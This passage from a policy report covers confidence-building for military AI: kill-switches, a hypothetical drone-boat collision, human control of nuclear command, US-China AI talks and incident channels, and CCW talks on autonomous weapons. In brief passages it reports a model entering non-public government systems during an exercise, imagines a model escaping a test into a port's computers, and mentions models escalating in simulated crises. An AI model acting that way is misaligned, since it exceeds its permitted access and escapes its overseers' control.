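One solution is a timer that turns the weapon off. But a six-hour timer could still allow six hours of attacks after a ceasefire. A weapon that turns itself off as soon as it loses contact would be safer, but an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. Commanders would be tempted to disable the feature in wartime, when they would need it most.

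The Pentagon has adopted part of this idea for its own forces. Its AI principles, in force since 2020, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. An agreement between rivals to build in such functions has only been proposed.

**Publishing testing policy.** A military that thinks its rivals are cutting corners may skip tests to keep up. To reduce that pressure, governments could publish how they test AI weapons without publishing the results. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of weapons, promoting strict reviews without sharing its own. But a government could describe excellent tests and then not do them, and a rival might learn from the published policy how to build weapons that work better. The United States has published a general policy on autonomous weapons, but an exchange of testing policies between rivals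 is still a proposal.

### A collision at two in the morning

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat from country A rams a frigate from country B in waters that both countries claim. Three of B's sailors die and the patrol boat sinks. Six more of the same type are nearby. A's navy says the software failed.

An hour later, B's captain has a damaged ship, a radar track and perhaps some video. He doesn't know whether someone was steering the boat, or whether the other six are about to do the same.

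A may not know much more. It knows what orders it gave, and it has whatever data the boat sent before it sank. But if the radio link was down, the most useful records are at the bottom of the sea, and an hour is probably too short to find a software fault anyway. If A says "the software failed", that may be an honest guess, and A's own leaders may wonder whether a local officer is hiding something.

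Now suppose A and B had agreed to give notice of patrols, mark their boats, keep them 500 metres from the other side's ships, and stop all boats of the same type after one is in a collision. They also had a hotline between duty officers.

| After one hour | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Was a person steering? | B has to guess | The boat was broadcasting that it was autonomous, though A could have faked this |
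| Was the patrol a surprise? | B may think A sent the boats to attack | A had announced the area and dates |
| Did the boat break a rule? | The two sides argue about what was safe | B's radar shows it inside the 500-metre limit |
| Who is talking? | Diplomats, perhaps after public accusations | Officers who know each other's procedures |
| What will the other six boats do? | B has no way to tell | A has promised to stop them, and B can watch |

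The last row probably matters most. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the collision is the start of an attack. If the collision was an accident, there is a 90% chance that A will stop the other boats within the hour. If it was the start of an attack, the chance is only 30%, because stopping would spoil the attack. When B sees the boats stop, it should lower its estimate to 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 25%. In the earlier version of Schelling's game with faster AI systems, a government does better to strike when the chance of attack is above about 29%, so B would have struck before the boats stopped but would now wait.

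These numbers are invented, and B would learn much less if A could stop the boats without disrupting its plan. A might also have meant to ram one ship as a warning and then stop. B couldn't use the agreement to find that out within an hour, and perhaps not ever. But B's decision that night depends more on whether a larger attack is coming than on whether this collision was deliberate.

The stop command might also fail if the same fault affected all seven boats. A could then use the hotline to warn B's ships to move away, which would embarrass A but be better than letting B find out for itself.

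### Objections

A government that rams a ship on purpose can blame the software. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, and easier still when there are no agreed rules. Rules would help because B could complain that A's boat broke the 500-metre limit without having to prove why it did. Negotiators could go further and make the owner responsible for any breach, whatever the cause.

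Governments could lie in this way before AI, by blaming a reckless captain. The excuse also gets weaker with repetition. If A reports four software failures in a year, all next to B's ships, B can compare the reports at the annual review. A would then have to admit either that it sends out boats it can't control or that it is lying. None of this would help much on the night of the first incident, when B has no others to compare it with.

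Some officials will object that rules reveal secrets. A minimum distance reveals little, because a rival can measure how close the boats come. Notices reveal where the boats will be, and testing policies may help a rival build more reliable weapons. CNAS says governments would have to weigh which is worse, an enemy whose weapons work well or one whose weapons have accidents. In peacetime, accident-prone weapons seem worse if the aim is to avoid an unwanted war, but a government that expects to fight soon may reasonably disagree.

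Predictability is a harder problem. If A's boats always turn away at 500 metres, B can drive them out of an area by sailing at them, and if they never fire first, B gets the first shot. The cargo ships that stopped in front of the Impeccable were already exploiting a careful crew's efforts to avoid collisions. An agreement can also prohibit such blocking, as the 1972 rules prohibit ships from hindering a formation. It can apply only in peacetime, when losing a position for a day does less harm than starting a war. These measures would reduce the problem, but a government willing to break the rules could still take advantage of one that follows them.

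This is also why some Americans distrust any deal with China. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) acknowledges China's poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but argues that the United States already has a policy on military AI and so could promote responsible behaviour without limiting its own weapons. That is a fair argument for holding talks, but it doesn't solve the problem of cheating.

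### What happened to the commission's advice

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 report, made five recommendations. Two directly concern crises with rivals, and the other three cover standards shared with allies, ways to verify limits, and research on keeping these weapons from spreading.

The commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Part of this proposal now has the grade "endorsed" because of the 2024 understanding with China. Russia may follow, as The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report in November that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals.

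Its other recommendation about rivals was to discuss AI and crisis stability in the existing strategic talks with Russia and to start similar talks with China. The commission hoped these talks might lead to a permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reported that they had not resumed the official dialogue before the 2026 summit. The permanent dialogue still appears to be only a proposal.

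The Washington Times (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had restored a high-level military dialogue in February that had been suspended since 2021. According to gCaptain (2026), the dialogue gives the top American commander in Europe a direct line to the chief of the Russian General Staff. It is a general military channel, but either officer could use it to explain an accident with a drone.

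## Have nuclear powers agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons?

Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain, France and China have publicly promised to keep people in control of them. When the UN General Assembly took up the subject in December 2025, it cited no such promise from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. China's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the other three countries also promised human control over steps before and after that decision.

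### Where AI could come in

Satellites watch for the heat of a rising missile, and radars track it. Analysts work out how many missiles are coming and where they will land, and planners give the leader a set of options. If the leader decides to launch, a communication system carries the order to crews in silos, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before firing.

Software could take over part of any of these steps, such as telling a missile from a wildfire, merging reports from many sensors, drafting options or routing an order around damaged links. At the extreme, it could fire a weapon without a crew. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders decide but must never decide for them. So the American military wants AI mainly in the steps that a promise to leave the decision to humans doesn't cover.

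Those steps can matter as much as the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the warning. If software had passed it straight to the Kremlin as a confirmed attack, Soviet leaders would still have decided for themselves whether to launch, as a promise of human control over the decision requires, but they would have based that decision on a false alarm.

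AI could also weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites and radar, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. If each falsely reported an attack on one day in 1,000, and the errors were independent, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if one AI model interpreted both sets of data, and misread the radar one time in ten when it misread the satellites, a double false alarm would occur about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, and the president would see what looked like two separate confirmations.

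Experts, including former military officials, have also warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" these systems and lead to a hasty launch, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

However, AI could make the same steps safer. If software cuts the analysis from ten minutes to two, the president has eight more minutes to think, unless the armed forces use that time to plan a faster launch.

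### What Washington, London, Paris and Beijing have promised

Britain, France and the United States were the first nuclear powers to commit to keeping humans in charge, in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and analysis, but each government can decide which actions are "critical". The three repeated the promise in October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), so the American commitment has survived a change of administration.

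The United States has also put a version of this commitment into its own policy and law. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop". In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the checks on whether an order is genuine, or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

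The United States has therefore adopted the commitment, but as a statement of policy, which has much less force than a ban. A stricter bill from 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The defence act also deals mostly with what happens after the president decides, and does little to prevent a decision based on a faulty warning.

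When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting also included the point about human control.

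The nuclear commitment consists of that one sentence, and the White House published no definition of control or plan for follow-up work. The statement only just counts as endorsed, because the evidence is each government's own summary of a conversation rather than a text both signed. Trump and Xi reached a separate understanding on military decisions in November 2026.

### The General Assembly vote

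Mexico tried to get all the nuclear powers to promise more. It began consultations in July 2025 and drafted what became UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also asked these states to report voluntarily to other governments on how they were carrying this out.

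The wordings differ most in the steps they cover:

| Step | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Britain, France and the US, 2022 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and analysis | No | Yes, if critical | Yes |
| Planning the options | No | Yes, if critical | Probably |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Sending and carrying out the order | No | Yes, if critical | Yes |

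The Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained.

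The resolution is not legally binding. It counts as endorsed in this report's terms, but only countries without nuclear weapons have endorsed it.

Britain, France and the United States gave one reason for voting no: the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. This doesn't explain much, because the Assembly did include a paragraph on benefits, although it was mainly about disarmament and reducing risk. Switzerland also wanted more on how AI might help prevent nuclear war, but voted yes. Japan had a similar concern about balance and abstained. (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) has both statements.) The three governments may have objected more to the demand for control over whole systems, or to the call to publish their policies, than to the limited coverage of AI's benefits.

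Russia's delegate raised deeper objections, arguing that such talks should mainly involve nuclear-armed states and form part of wider discussions on strategic stability. He called the resolution premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any promise would be open to "varied interpretations", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He was right that shared definitions were missing, but that is also a reason to start writing them, and Russia opposed any discussion in the Assembly.

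In a separate vote, eight governments opposed the paragraph putting the subject on the following year's agenda, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Egypt, which voted yes, complained that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, which had "still elected to turn their back".

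Pakistan had sounded more willing. According to Dawn, its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited" and called AI-driven command and control a grave danger. But he was speaking about military AI in general and made no promise about Pakistan's own nuclear weapons.

India's position is less clear. It voted for a broader resolution on military AI that autumn (India, 2025), but the vote doesn't commit it to anything on nuclear command. India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to fire only after a nuclear attack has less reason to use software to speed up its decision, although it still needs to know who attacked.

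### The 2026 treaty conference

The parties to the NPT met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The first draft of their final document called for maintaining effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many governments supported this call, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Several wanted the document to explicitly require nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control over decisions to use the weapons.

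They got neither. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) compares the last two versions of the document and reports that the final one dropped the language on AI in nuclear command. He writes that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. This is one observer's account, but it is consistent with what Russia had told the Assembly. If he is right, the United States, Britain, France and China could all accept some text on the subject, which suggests that they had objected to Mexico's wording more than to the principle.

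Keeping the passage on human control would have made no difference, because the conference failed to agree on any final document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes this largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions.

In early December 2026, the 75 countries that had ratified a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons altogether, ended their conference with a call for human control of these weapons. This call, too, came from governments without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

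### What are the promises worth?

The case for promising to keep the launch decision in human hands is modest. Such a promise doesn't require any country to give up a weapon or show a rival its software, and it is clear enough for two leaders to agree on in one meeting. Their experts can then start to work out what information the person making the decision needs to see, and for how long.

The experts have had little chance to ask so far, because the official US-Chinese dialogue on AI stalled after its 2024 meeting. The reported three-way talks with Russia are a better sign, and they may have been easier to start because the United States and China had already made a promise. RSIS similarly calls Resolution 80/23 a platform for further dialogue. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, is less hopeful and points to rivalry and uneven commitments among governments.

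Critics reply that the promise forbids something nobody planned to do, since leaders already have a strong selfish reason not to let a computer start a nuclear war. This is mostly right, but the Soviet Union came close to an exception in the 1980s, when it built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. By most accounts, officials could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would let a small crew in a bunker order a launch. Its designers had considered leaving out the crew. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might consider this again, and a public promise would make it a little harder to go ahead.

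The promise is also very difficult to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show what software does in a command bunker. This does limited harm while governments want to keep the decision to launch for themselves anyway. It would do more if one of them came to believe that a rival had automated its response and would always be faster.

I think the missing definition of control is the more serious problem.

 

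Three presidents who promised to keep humans in control could all claim that a human made the decision, even if they had very different opportunities to exercise judgment. Suppose the first has ten minutes, the sensor data and an officer who disagrees with the software. The second has one minute and a screen with a single recommended option, perhaps from the kind of model that escalated in simulated crises. The third approved a rule months ago that software applies when the warning arrives.

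### Wordings that would answer the critics

China and Russia could accept the phrase that Britain, France and the United States already use. Its call for human control over actions that inform a decision would cover warnings as well as orders, and would restrict uses of AI that armed forces want.

A definition of control would have to address the cases of the second and third presidents. It could require a person to decide after the warning arrives, with access to the evidence behind any recommendation and the freedom to reject it. That would exclude a rule approved months earlier. Several governments at the NPT conference wanted to specify "effective" control, but that would not exclude such a rule, because "effective control" is as open to interpretation as "control".

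Governments could also agree that AI may never raise the alert level of nuclear forces by itself, and that no single model may interpret every source of warning. The second rule would keep the satellite and radar warnings in the earlier example independent of each other.

Nuclear powers will probably resist the most precise commitments to allow time for a launch decision. If the president were guaranteed ten minutes, an attacker would know how long the missiles were likely to stay in their silos. A general duty to allow time for checking would reveal less but be easier to evade.

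No wording of a commitment solves the problem of verifying that states comply with it. Publishing national policies, as the Assembly urged, would help a little, because a country's own officers and legislators could then object if the government broke its rules. This safeguard would be more useful in the United States, Britain and France than in China and Russia.

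## What have the United States and China agreed about military AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also says Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. None of the public statements limits any weapon, and most are only a sentence or two long.

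### The Geneva talks of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in what Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes as the first dialogue on AI between the two governments. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments announced no joint measures, and Geopolitechs describes the meeting as preparation for later talks.

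The Geneva dialogue lasted a single day and then stopped for more than two years, although Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved the most advanced systems.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent describing a narrower plan, in which the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models,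 but neither he nor the spokesman mentioned armed forces.

The two governments disagreed about the summit as a whole in much the same way. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their official summaries and found that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

Economic officials held the next talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that they discussed a channel for AI concerns. China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of these trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This description evidently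 excluded the earlier talks in Geneva.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
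| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any person, so an American reference to an "SI incident" can sound much more exotic than it is. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". This difference is mostly cosmetic. The lack of a definition in either text matters more, because it leaves unclear whether the software that recognises trucks for a drone would count under either name.

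*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that both governments also said at the summit that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to sign a memorandum on communicating in crises and preventing them. Because the September statement records only an agreement to sign, it puts the memorandum at "endorsed". Wu quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw the emphasis on lower-level officials as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would be a real change, since stability has so far depended heavily on how well the two presidents get on.

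The incident channel is also endorsed. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said it would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He said he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary listed none of those topics. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert.

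The dialogue has got further. If the commerce ministry is right about September, it has met at least once and is just barely in operation. Bessent had told an American broadcaster that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen about two months later, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The leaders met there in November, but it is unclear whether the officials held their own session or whether anyone has used the channel.

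### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's description of the result on CNBC the next day. He said that under the agreement people must take part in "any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

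He seems to have meant these as the same thing, but they would have very different effects. If the Ukrainian account is right, software picked the exact target for the Russian drone that killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. A rule that humans must take part in "any military decisions" would forbid that, provided that choosing a target is a decision. A ban on autonomy in "major military actions" probably wouldn't, because one drone strike is not a major action. A rule about how an operation is *launched* would allow a president to approve a war and leave every target after that to software. The United States and China could follow such a rule without changing anything they do now.

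The word "major" is also a problem because crises often begin with something small, like the uncrewed patrol boat that rammed a frigate in the earlier example. Nobody would call that a major operation, but two nuclear powers should want a human to have approved it. Negotiators could solve this by defining "major" by who is attacked rather than by the size of the attack, so that it covered any use of force against the other country's troops, ships, aircraft, satellites or territory. A single shot at a Chinese frigate would then need a human decision. This definition would be easier to accept because neither country would have to change how it fights anyone else, though it would do nothing for civilians in other wars.

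China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer and does not mention military operations. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders as far apart and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

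Both governments' summaries of Biden and Xi's 2024 nuclear statement included its key point. For Shenzhen, the part about military operations rests on Bessent's account, which calls for some caution because he wanted to present the trip as a success. But he said on television that Xi was a party to the agreement, which Beijing could easily have contradicted, and his description fits what Xi said in public. The two presidents probably did say something like this to each other. The general idea that humans should control AI counts as endorsed, but the specific understanding about military operations does not until China's government confirms it.

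In defense of the understanding, leaders often settle a principle first and leave the text to their officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to remove the doubt. They could do so with little effort by both issuing the same sentence.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. A little evidence supports him. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and Xi still came and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, American restrictions had been one of China's main complaints.

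### Does anyone answer the phone?

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. The equipment works, but US officials have had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to talk when it mattered most.

In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had been aiming at a Yugoslav military agency and had the wrong location. President Clinton tried to call China's president, Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing there. The US ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take his call. In February 2023, after an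 American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

Analysts usually give two explanations. Chinese officers and diplomats can't say much until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, which takes time in a crisis. Chinese leaders also suspect that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Chinese officials have reportedly compared these lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed.

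The first of these is more worrying for an AI channel. If a drone boat has rammed a frigate, an answer after two days of meetings is little better than no answer. The seat belt objection is weaker here, because a rule about reporting software failures doesn't make it safer to send a spy plane along the Chinese coast.

China also cancels military talks to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which officers from both countries regularly discuss safety at sea and in the air. The meetings resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. By comparison, the Soviet Union and the United States went ahead with their 1980 review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement a few months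 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Written rules have had a mixed record too. In 2014 the two defence ministries signed one memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on how their forces should behave when they meet. A year later they added rules for encounters between aircraft and a procedure for using the defence telephone line in a crisis. That procedure was more than seven years old when Beijing declined Austin's call about the balloon. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The count comes from only one side, but the memorandum on behaviour was probably not restraining Chinese pilots much by then.

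This poor record includes one clear success. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that none was coming. Li took that call and another from Milley in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. The calls addressed the danger in Schelling's model, that a government might strike because it wrongly expects to be struck.

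One likely reason Li answered when others had not is that no incident had occurred yet, the public knew nothing about the calls, and he did not have to defend or condemn anyone. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, each incident was already on the news, and any Chinese official who picked up the phone risked looking weak.

If that's right, the new channel could be more useful for some AI incidents than for others. If an American model escaped from a test and got into a Chinese port's computers, and only a few engineers had noticed so far, a quiet warning would have a good chance of reaching someone willing to listen. The channel would probably help less if an autonomous boat killed three Chinese sailors, because that would be much more like what happened in 2001.

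The maritime agreement, at least, is in operation again, and the two militaries could use it to discuss uncrewed ships and aircraft.

### How could the channel work?

The September statements leave nearly every practical question open. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common idea of how to respond to one, so a technical failure could still look like an attack (summarised in EconoTimes). The two countries could settle much of this by deciding who runs the channel, what it covers, and whether to use it between emergencies.

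The channel between the two countries looks civilian rather than military so far, since it came out of trade talks and Bessent describes it as a way to report incidents with each country's models. A civilian channel makes sense for some incidents. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. Had the model entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Beijing could have taken it for American espionage. A civilian official, helped by an engineer, could have explained what the model was doing and offered the company's logs, whereas a call from an American general might have made the event look worse.

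But a finance official can't say whether six more patrol boats are about to ram something. A Chinese duty officer needs to talk to an American one who can see where the boats are and order them to stop. The obvious answer is to have two lines, and to tell the people on each to transfer calls meant for the other. The AI channel and the military memorandum from the September summit could become those two lines. As publicly described, though, the memorandum has no provision for AI and the channel has none for weapons, so neither may cover an accident with an autonomous weapon.

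A narrow channel would carry only warnings about events that the other side might mistake for an attack, so its staff would know that every call was serious. A broad channel could also deal with stolen models, criminals who use AI to design weapons, and the other risks that Bessent talked about in May. This would give officials more practice and more reasons to keep the line open, but many of the calls would not be urgent.

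Urgent calls and a regular dialogue can be combined if the governments set a strict test for when to call. For example, each government could promise to call within an hour of learning that one of its AI systems had entered, damaged or fired on something belonging to the other country without its operators intending it. Everything else could wait for the next meeting of the dialogue.

Such a rule has weaknesses. A government caught spying could falsely claim that its model had escaped its control, just as a navy could blame software for a deliberate ramming. A rival might also learn from a truthful report which of its own networks are easy to break into, or how good the reporting country's models have become at breaking in. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even that.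 Governments would also depend on private companies, which build most of the best models, to tell them about incidents. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to notify each other within an hour would help little if a company took a month to tell Washington.

A hotline that officials use only in emergencies costs little to run and involves no regular talks that either government could walk out of. But officials who have never spoken before will take longer to understand each other, and the equipment and contact list may be out of date.

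Regular use also lets each side learn something from whether the other answers. Suppose American leaders put the chance that a strange event is the start of a Chinese attack at 30%, and they call Beijing. If China answers only one call in five whatever is going on, its silence gives them no reason to change that estimate. Now suppose the two sides have practised every month. If the event was an accident, China picks up 95% of the time. If it was the start of an attack, China picks up only half the time, because it would rather not be asked questions. An answer should then lower the Americans' estimate to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 18%. That is below the 29% threshold in the faster version of Schelling's game, so an answer alone would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

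The same arithmetic can also be dangerous. With a well-practised line, silence should raise the estimated chance of an attack from 30% to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 81%. That is reasonable if silence really does suggest an attack, but it would be disastrous if China had stopped answering because of a visit to Taiwan.

A reliable channel that one side sometimes switches off for political reasons could be more dangerous than one that nobody ever trusted. The two governments could write into the memorandum that the channel stays open when they suspend other talks. China might break that promise, but a scheduled test call would at least let Washington find out before the next collision, so that it wouldn't treat China's silence then as a signal.

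## Why have UN talks on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, including China, Russia and the United States. More than half of them want to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, but they have not been able to start because the CCW decides by consensus and Russia and the United States have objected. On 21 November 2026, after twelve years of meetings, the parties gave themselves two more years to write an "instrument" and postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding.

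### How one country can stop 127 others

The CCW's rules about weapons are mostly in its five protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A country that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and can choose which. The newest protocol, on unexploded shells and other remnants of war, dates from 2003.

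Consensus means that a decision passes if no party formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying quiet, but one objection is enough to stop a treaty, a mandate for talks or even a meeting's agenda. Many other UN bodies can settle such disputes by a vote. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Magnus Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned from an aspiration into a requirement.

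A government may block a protocol it could simply decline to join because a treaty can affect countries outside it. Once most governments have called a weapon unlawful, using it becomes more politically damaging, and allies may refuse to take part. In time the rule can also become customary law.

The consensus rule does have an advantage: any text adopted under it has the consent of the countries that build the weapons. Singapore's delegate made this point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

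### From 2013 to 2026

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings from 2014. A formal expert group followed in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The central one, quoted in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), is that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained", which did not require any party to give up a weapon.

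Supporters of a ban hoped for more from the December 2021 review conference, which the parties hold about every five years to take stock, but it failed. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, named the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban.

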